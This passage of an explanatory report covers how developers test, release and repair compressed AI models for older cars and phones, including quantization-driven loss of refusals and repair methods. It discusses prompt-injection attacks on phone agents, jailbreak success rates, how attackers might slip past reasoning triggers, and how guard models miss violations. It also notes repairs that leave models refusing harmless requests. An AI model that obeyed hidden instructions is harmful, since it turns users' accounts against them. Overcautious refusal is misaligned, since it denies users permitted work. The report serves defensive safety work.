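Errors by an AI judge usually make two versions look more alike than they are. Suppose the reference fails on 2% of prompts and the backport on 4%, and the judge mislabels one answer in ten at random. The measured failure rates will be 11.6% and 13.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. To detect this smaller gap as reliably, the developer needs about 5,000 prompts per version instead of 610.

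In Kadadekar's study, replacing the judge changed none of the ten cases in which refusals had fallen sharply while quality fell little or not at all. That is reassuring for losses of 10 points or more, but a judge that can detect losses that large may be too imprecise for a margin of half a point. Kadadekar also flagged any version for which the judge's measure of refusals differed by at least 20 points from a measure based on phrases typical of refusals. A developer can do the same, and have people read every answer that the judge marks as a lost refusal and a random sample of the rest.

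A test set also leaves out whole kinds of behaviour. Kadadekar's test set did not cover privacy leaks, non-English prompts or attacks spread over several messages, so even a perfect result would be no evidence about those.

People may also behave differently with the new version. Suppose the old driving software made 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 95% of them, leaving 0.5 uncorrected. If the backport makes 6 but drivers trust it more and correct only 90%, 0.6 are left, so driving is slightly more dangerous even though the software has improved. Closed-loop simulation can't reveal this unless it includes realistic drivers, so the developer has to look for it once customers have the backport.

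### Releasing to a small group first

The first release is an experiment as well as a precaution. The developer should choose the first group at random from customers willing to take part and keep a similar group on the old version for comparison. Choosing careful drivers, as Tesla reportedly did for v14 Lite, would spoil the comparison.

Rare faults are hard to detect in small groups. Suppose 1% of the older computers fail every year and an update doubles that rate. Over four weeks, 10,000 updated cars would have about 15 failures and 10,000 cars without the update would have about 8, and a comparison would detect the difference only about half the time. Every car reports temperatures, though, so a rise of 5°C would be obvious in a few hundred cars. A developer can learn most from a small group by measuring things it can record on every trip, such as temperature, late decisions and drivers'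 corrections.

The release can then grow in proportion to the evidence. Under the rule derived from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, each stage should involve no more driving than all the stages before it. A release that starts with 1,000 cars and follows this rule weekly would reach 300,000 cars in its eleventh week. Tesla went from a small group to all eligible owners in about three weeks. Supervision partly justifies the faster pace, but only if drivers stay attentive.

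At each step, the developer applies the stop rules it wrote at the start. It should also keep the old version ready to reinstall, and test that the device can go back to it.

### Who has to approve new vehicle software

In the United States, carmakers generally need no federal approval before they change a car's software. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, they certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must tell the federal regulator within five working days and offer owners a remedy, which is usually free and can be another software update. Waymo's June 2026 recall over construction zones fell under this law.

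The stronger version therefore has no federal approval that could cover the weaker one. The legal test for a defect is whether it creates an unreasonable risk, which is close to the third comparison above. Knowing that a backport is worse than its teacher or better than the old version does not settle whether it is defective. California requires permits for driverless cars, but its list of changes that need new approval does not include a different computer.

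Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers later changes to the software. Its full text (UN, 2021) requires a manufacturer to check, before issuing an update, that it is compatible with the last known hardware and software of each target vehicle. The manufacturer must also have a process for assessing whether an update that changes a car's functions means that "test results no longer cover the vehicle", and must record that the update itself has passed verification and validation.

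These are the right questions to ask about a backport, but the manufacturer answers them first. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes the regulation as audit-based, meaning the authority mainly examines the manufacturer's processes. The certificate for those processes lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects the technical performance or documentation the regulation covers. The authority can then accept the change under the existing approval or demand a further test report.

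An approval covers a type of vehicle, so a newer car's approval doesn't automatically extend to an older car that receives a compressed version of its software. Older cars may also fall outside the regulation. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the regulation has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new types of mass-produced car whose approved features the manufacturer updates after sale, and since July 2024 to all new types. Many of the cars that most need a backport predate both dates.

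The regulation's rule on restoring old software is also narrow. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The rule doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly.

Regulators are still working out how to treat old and new hardware. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would separate software versions for registered vehicles from those for new vehicles when the hardware changes in production. It would also avoid duplicate tests where possible, which makes sense for a function that doesn't depend on the changed part. A test of how the car plans a lane change might carry over to a car with different headlights, but not to one with a slower computer.

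The UN adopted a new regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of a March meeting. This gives a developer room to argue that some old evidence still applies to new hardware, but it also leaves much to the assessor's judgement. In May the working group still listed "system updates and thresholds" among its topics, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

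### Rules for smaller and changed language models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more explicit about derived models. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Many small models that run on phones will therefore fall outside it.

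The code lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The copy in *AI Act Documents* sets three conditions for each risk:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
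- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The reference model must have completed the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the code appeared. If the model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

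If a model qualifies for every identified risk, the company doesn't need to use outside evaluators, publish a summary of its safety report or update that report every six months, but it still has to assess the model before release. This is the clearest case in which a stronger model's assessment covers part of what a weaker one would otherwise need.

A weaker model easily meets the second condition, because compression and distillation into a smaller network usually reduce a model's abilities. The third condition should catch lost refusals, but it covers only known differences, and a developer that hasn't tested refusals may not know of any. That ignorance would be hard to defend now that several studies have found large losses after compression. The code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty. Regulators could close the gap by requiring companies to compare refusals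 directly before claiming that a compressed model is similarly safe.

The code also applies to changes in a model that is already on sale. If a deliberate change materially alters the model's abilities or tendencies, the company must update its report and complete the underlying assessment before it releases the change. The code's examples of such changes are further training, new tools and more computing power during use. A 4-bit version that refuses far fewer dangerous requests has clearly changed in its tendencies, although the code doesn't list quantization as an example. The code treats widely used versions as part of the model, and it states that the computing resources available when a model runs can affect how well its safeguards work.

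Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Help with a burglary or a false tip to the police would normally be too small a harm to count, so even a developer that fully complies with the code decides for itself how to handle many of a backport's safety properties.

The leading labs' safety frameworks have a similar gap, because they mostly base the level of protection on a model's dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered distilled models whose capabilities had increased unexpectedly and significantly. Anthropic took the same approach when it gave Haiku 4.5 lighter safeguards.

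For harm that takes expertise, approval of the stronger model can reasonably cover the weaker one. If a large model can't give useful help with a biological weapon even without its safeguards, a weaker model distilled from it on ordinary text probably can't either, and light tests can confirm that. But a compressed model could stay below every capability threshold and still comply with a fifth of the ordinary harmful requests that the original refused.

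## Repairing lost safety or restricting what the weaker system may do

When a backport fails a test, the developer can often still release it in some form. The table lists the options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The order can change with the number of machines, because a hardware upgrade that costs billions for a million cars may be affordable for ten delivery robots.

| Remedy | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
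|---|---|---|
| Compress less | The device has memory and time to spare. | The system is slower and hotter. |
| Repair the model | The original behaved safely and the smaller version doesn't. | Repair can damage something that passed. |
| Add an independent check | Bad outputs are easier to spot than to prevent. | The check has to fit on the same device. |
| Narrow the domain | The failure occurs only in known conditions. | Customers get less. |
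| Keep a person supervising | Errors are visible and leave time to react. | Attention fades when errors are rare. |
| Replace the hardware | The device can't see or compute enough. | The developer pays for every unit. |
| Do not release | Nothing else brings the risk within the limit. | The old version stays in use. |

After changing the model, the developer has to repeat all the tests, including those the backport passed.

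### Compressing less

Using more bits per weight needs no new method, and in Kadadekar's tests language models kept nearly all their refusals at five and six bits. But the larger model may not fit in a device's memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, 5.3 at six, 4.4 at five and 3.5 at four. *Constraint-Driven Model Optimization* (2026) considers such a model on a phone with a 4-gigabyte limit. Its 4-bit weights need 3.5 to 4 gigabytes, and the attention cache and other software also need memory, so 5-bit weights would not fit. According to earlier research cited in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), going above six bits needs more memory than smartphones have available.

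A developer can also keep the extra bits for only some of the weights. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* describes a method that keeps the 60% of weights most important for safety at 16 bits. The resulting models resisted harmful instructions better than ordinary 4-bit AWQ versions, and often better than the originals. If the other weights have four bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, and the 7-billion-parameter model would need 9.8 gigabytes. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits would reduce that to 5.6 gigabytes.

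Using more bits may not improve a model's robustness, fairness or ethics scores. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, found that these scores changed erratically across compression levels and methods.

### Adding safety to the quantization step

Ordinary quantization tries to preserve a model's outputs on ordinary text, and nothing in it specifically rewards refusals. Wee and colleagues add a safety term, in a method they call Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ). It compares the quantized model with two others: the finished chat model, and the same model before its training in helpfulness and safety. The method has four steps:

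1. Add an adjustable transformation T and its inverse to each layer. At full precision they cancel out, since WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X), but they change the numbers that the computer will round.
2. Run all three models on 128 passages of ordinary text and compare the probabilities they give to the next token.
3. Adjust T to reduce the loss below.
4. Merge T into the weights and round them.

L = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − 0.75 × KL(earlier ‖ quantized)

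The chat term covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. The other term covers the 500 tokens on which the chat model and its earlier version differ most. Because this term has a minus sign, it rewards the quantized model for moving away from the earlier version.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 while the earlier version gives it 0.1. If rounding lowers the quantized model's probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the chat term rises by 0.19, and the safety term brings the total increase in the loss to 0.52. But the loss is lower at 0.8 than at the chat model's own 0.6, so the method could make a model overcautious. A developer that uses it should also test the model on harmless requests.

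On SafetyBench, a test of safety questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6% before compression. With weights and intermediate results at four bits, it scored 57.5% under the best ordinary method and 60.1% under CAQ, which recovered about half the loss. For Qwen2 7B, CAQ recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost. The Llama result may also overstate CAQ's benefit, because the setting used, 0.75, was the best of five on this same test. The other four scored between 58.1% and 59.0%.

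CAQ adds little computing time. Quantizing Llama 2 7B took 26 minutes on one data-centre processor instead of 22, and the finished model runs no slower. SafetyBench mainly measures whether a model recognises unsafe choices, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Wee and colleagues also report that, on Qwen2 7B, CAQ did best against a standard set of harmful prompts.

### Restoring the gap between harmful and harmless prompts

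In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair damage from earlier training. They start with the safe model from before the damage and fit a simple classifier for each layer, which separates the layer's activity on harmful prompts from its activity on harmless ones. The classifier computes a score, w·h + b, where h is the layer's activity and w and b are learned numbers.

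They then quantize the damaged model layer by layer, using 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones. On harmless prompts, they choose the rounding that best preserves the layer's output. On harmful prompts, they minimise

ln(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

This loss is 2.13 when the score is −2, on the harmless side, and 0.13 when it is +2, on the harmful side. Minimising it trains the network to represent harmful prompts as harmful again, which should trigger the refusals it had already learned.

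The researchers created the damage by training Llama 2 7B on data that was 10% malicious examples and 90% ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers and its accuracy on a broad exam.

| Version | Harmful answers | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Repaired, 8-bit weights and activity | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| Repaired, 4-bit weights, 16-bit activity | 13.6% | 45.4% |
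| Repaired, 4-bit weights and activity | 2.9% | 28.4% |

The last version gives the fewest harmful answers because it barely works. Random guessing would score 25% on this exam, and Tan and colleagues call the version's low harmful score meaningless.

The 8-bit repair is impressive given that it took about 40 minutes on a single high-end gaming graphics card. But the damage came from training, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can restore refusals lost to rounding. The method may be more useful after distillation on harmless data, which also erodes refusals. The researchers did not measure how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests.

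### Training the student on its own answers

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) repairs refusals with further training instead of quantization. It first makes a teacher out of the student model itself. It compares the model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then adds that direction at one layer. The resulting teacher refuses all requests, even harmless ones.

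Copying the teacher completely would ruin the student. The researchers therefore find the 50 tokens whose probability the added direction raises most consistently, such as the start of "Sorry" or "illegal". The student then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training moves it towards the teacher only on those 50 tokens. Because the student trains on its own answers, a method called on-policy distillation, it also learns how to continue after starting an answer badly.

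| Student | Successful attacks, before | After | General ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The method cut successful attacks by about two thirds in the Qwen models but hardly helped Llama 3 8B. It also depends on choosing the tokens correctly. When the researchers chose them from the original Llama 3 8B's answers instead of the teacher's, most of them were paragraph breaks, and the attack success rate on one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 1% to 75%.

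Li and colleagues tested uncompressed models, so a developer would have to quantize the repaired student and test it again. The method also needs a model that can still refuse. If compression has removed most of that ability, the developer should go back to the uncompressed model, repair it, and then compress it again.

### Reasoning only about suspicious requests

A small model can resist jailbreaks better if it reasons about safety before answering, but reasoning about every request is slow on a phone. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason only when a request looks like a jailbreak.

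In the first phase, a 14-billion-parameter teacher writes out its reasoning about harmful requests and the student learns to copy it. The researchers then collect jailbreaks that worked on the original small model. In the second phase, the student practises reasoning about 1,500 of these jailbreaks, directly answering 1,750 ordinary tasks, and directly refusing 1,000 plainly harmful requests. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

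| Training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Average answer length on a common-sense test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.8% | 29 tokens |
| Direct refusals | 23.3% | 30 tokens |
| Reasoning about every request | 11.7% | 317 tokens |
| EASE | 6.9% | 31 tokens |

Shi and colleagues say EASE lowers attack success by up to 17%, apparently meaning percentage points, compared with training on direct refusals. The comparison somewhat favours EASE because the jailbreaks for its second phase came from the training part of the same collection as the test. But EASE also did well on other collections, and it reduced the rate from 17.3% to 11.9% on harmful requests from real conversations.

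EASE also lowered the success rate of PAIR from 40% to 2%. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers, but it doesn't use knowledge of how EASE works. An attacker with that knowledge could try to make a harmful request look ordinary, so that the model never starts to reason. Even without such an attacker, the three EASE models reasoned about only 78% to 81% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak.

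The main results for CAQ, Q-realign and SafeSteer all come from tests that use standard harmful prompts and include no attacks designed to defeat the repair. That is a serious omission for a published method running on a phone, because an attacker can buy the phone and experiment with it.

Repair may also leave safety too weak in the smallest models. In *THINKSAFE* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues tell a model that a request is harmful, then train it on its own refusals. This lowered harmful responses on HarmBench from 68.4% to 40.4% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training the same model to refuse without reasoning left the rate at 43.9% and made the model refuse 83.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.4% under their method.

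### A separate check on the car's path

A developer can leave the model unchanged and have something else check its output. Waymo says a separate AI system in its cars checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path violates one or risks a collision.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that single-network systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo advocates also favour Waymo, which has a long head start. The company has not published how often its check intervenes or how many dangerous paths it misses.

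A check is less useful if it fails in the same situations as the model. Suppose a driving model proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the check misses 1% of them. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every million miles. But if a fifth of the dangerous paths involve obstacles that neither the model nor the check can detect, one gets through about every 48,000 miles. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, which should reduce such shared errors. In an older car with only blurry cameras, the check would use the same images as the model.

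### Fitting a guard onto a phone

For language models, the usual check is a second model, called a guard, that screens the user's request, the answer or both. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, tested a guard that replaces unsafe answers with a refusal. Adding a guard of about the same size to a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters raised the share of harmful prompts that got safe answers from 71% to 99%. But a larger guard from the same family judged the answers, and it may share some of the smaller guard's mistakes.

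The guard doubled the memory needed and more than doubled the computation per token. The user also has to wait, because the guard runs only after the model has finished its answer. Such a guard can't run on a phone whose memory is already full.

The researchers instead train the guard's behaviour into a soft prompt. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers (a vector). A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, here 100, placed before the user's message. These vectors need not correspond to words, and training adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed.

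During training, the model answers a prompt and the guard classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. Training then adjusts the soft prompt's vectors so that the model learns to reproduce safe answers and to refuse where its answer was unsafe. One version of the method reduces the total variation distance between the model with the soft prompt and the model with the guard, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If that distance is 0.05, their shares of unsafe answers differ by at most 5 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts on which the developer measured the distance.

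The soft prompt increased memory use by less than 1% and computation by less than 10%. On two of the 4-bit models, it improved the safety score by about 20%. It also lowered accuracy in school mathematics on a phone, from 52.5% to 48.5% with one version of the method and to 45.1% with another. The researchers call the loss minimal, but it could matter to a customer who uses the assistant for homework.

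The soft prompt also lacks the independent check that a separate guard provides. The model that writes the answer must also recognise when to refuse, so a jailbreak that deceives the model gets past the check too. On a collection of jailbreaks, the improvement was only a little over 5%. Anyone who controls the software on the phone can also delete the vectors.

An agent needs a guard that examines actions as well as text. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a 2-billion-parameter guard for agents that operate phone apps. Before each action, the guard reads the screen and updates a short record of what the user authorised. If a message on the screen tells the agent to pay someone else, the guard can compare the recipient with that record. The table compares a 4-bit version running on a phone chip with the much larger cloud model that trained it.

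| | Guard on the phone | Guard in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Violations correctly stopped | 71.4% | 95.5% |
| Violations allowed | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless tasks interrupted | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Typical time per action | 4.7 s | 5.1 s |

The phone version allows more than five times as many violations as the cloud version, but the cloud version sends every screen, including private messages and bank balances, to a company's server. The small guard stopped only 72.8% of violations even before quantization, so compression was not the main problem. The guard also needs about 3.9 gigabytes of memory on top of the agent's own, and takes about 47 seconds to check a task of ten actions. An imperfect guard can still help. In a separate test with the uncompressed guard, fully successful attacks on a larger agent fell from 13 to 3 in 110 tasks, and the agent completed 58 tasks instead of 48.

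### Reducing speed or removing tasks

A restriction works best when the developer knows what causes the failure and can enforce the limit outside the weak model. For a car that sees less far, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed. If the car detects a stopped vehicle at distance d, brakes at a and responds after a delay L, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = a × (√(L² + 2d/a) − L)

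A car that detects obstacles 80 metres away, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in time from about 63 miles per hour. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, that speed falls to about 52. A developer might therefore set the car's speed limit at 50. But a car doing 50 among cars doing 65 creates a new danger, so it would be better to keep it off freeways and allow it on slower roads.

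For a software agent, the developer can remove actions. If the program around the model gives it no way to send email, a hidden instruction can't make the model send one. Writing "never send email" in the model's instructions is much weaker, because it relies on the model that failed the test to obey. Anthropic made a similar choice when it withheld auto mode from its smallest model.

Removing actions doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous even without tools, and a list of forbidden topics works only if something can reliably recognise them.

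### How well people supervise

A person can catch errors that no automatic check anticipates. But psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, and errors become rarer as the software improves.

As in the earlier example of drivers who trusted a backport too much, lost attention can cancel out an improvement in the software, but only up to a point:

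| Software makes a dangerous error every | Driver misses | An error goes uncorrected every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 5% | 2,000 miles |
| 500 miles | 30% | 1,667 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 100% | 10,000 miles |

In this example, software that makes a fifth as many errors is slightly more dangerous overall, but software that makes a hundredth as many is safer even if the driver never watches the road. The figures for missed errors are invented, so a developer has to measure them for its own customers.

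The public evidence on these systems gives reason for concern, but it doesn't reliably show how often people miss a dangerous error. Neither the video of the Tesla running over a log nor the 97% approval rate in Claude Code measures this. To measure it, a developer could show drivers staged hazards in a simulator after long uneventful stretches. For an agent, it could occasionally show users a fake dangerous request that has no effect if they approve it.

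Time also limits what a supervisor can do. A driver who needs two seconds to look up and react travels 58 metres in that time at 65 miles per hour, but only 22 metres at 25 miles per hour. Supervision therefore works better at lower speeds.

Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the strategy of improving driver assistance until it can drive alone. A developer that adds a supervisor to make up for a failed test will still need new evidence before removing that supervisor.

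### Replacing the hardware or not releasing

New hardware is the right remedy when the old device lacks information or backup equipment, because changing the model can't supply either. Retrofits are expensive, as Tesla's unresolved promise to provide them shows, and the upgraded device needs its own tests.

Withholding the backport is the least expensive option, but the developer may lose the whole product. It also isn't always the safest option. If the older version runs twice as many red lights as the backport, withholding the backport leaves the more dangerous software on the road. The developer then has to release the backport with its limits intact or restrict the older version too. A new product has no older version to leave on the road, so a failure that the developer can't repair or contain is sufficient reason not to release it.

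### A worked decision

Suppose a company has a phone assistant with 4 billion 4-bit parameters. It can summarise messages and web pages, draft and send replies, and make purchases. The app can use up to 4 gigabytes, of which the weights take up 2 and everything else takes up 0.8.

The assistant passes its tests of refusals, helpfulness, privacy, speed and heat, but it obeys 9% of the instructions that attackers hide in messages and web pages. The original model obeys 2%, and the fixed limit is 4%. The company tries the remedies in turn.

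| Remedy | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use six bits | It obeys 6%, needs 3.8 gigabytes and writes about a third fewer tokens per second. | Reject |
| Train it on pages with hidden instructions | It obeys 5% and now refuses too many harmless requests. | Keep working on it |
| Add a guard like MobileGrail on the phone | The total rises to 6.7 gigabytes. | Does not fit |
| Use a guard in the cloud | Every screen leaves the phone, and the guard fails offline. | Reject |
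| Remove sending and purchases | Hidden instructions can't trigger either. | Accept |

The company might try to keep sending and purchasing enabled by asking the user to approve each action. If the phones encounter 100,000 hidden instructions a month, the assistant obeys 9,000 of them. If users approve 97% of dangerous actions too, 8,730 go through. The original model would have obeyed only 2,000 without any approval step, so approval is a poor substitute for fixing the model.

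The company therefore releases an assistant that can read, summarise and draft. The app's code blocks the other actions and stops the assistant from opening links, since a link can carry private text to an attacker's server. To send a reply, the user has to copy the draft into the messaging app. This is less convenient, but it involves the user more than tapping "approve" does.

Some risk remains, because a hidden instruction could still make the assistant give the wrong account for paying a bill when it writes a summary. The company tests for this separately, shows the source next to each summary and sets a limit on how many summaries an attack may alter. If the assistant exceeded that limit, the company would also have to stop it from summarising text from strangers.

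The company can restore sending and purchases when a repaired version passes every test, or on newer phones with enough memory for a guard, provided that the assistant and guard together meet the 4% limit. If the assistant had instead failed by giving detailed help with a nerve agent, removing its tools would not have contained the harm, and the company should not have released it.
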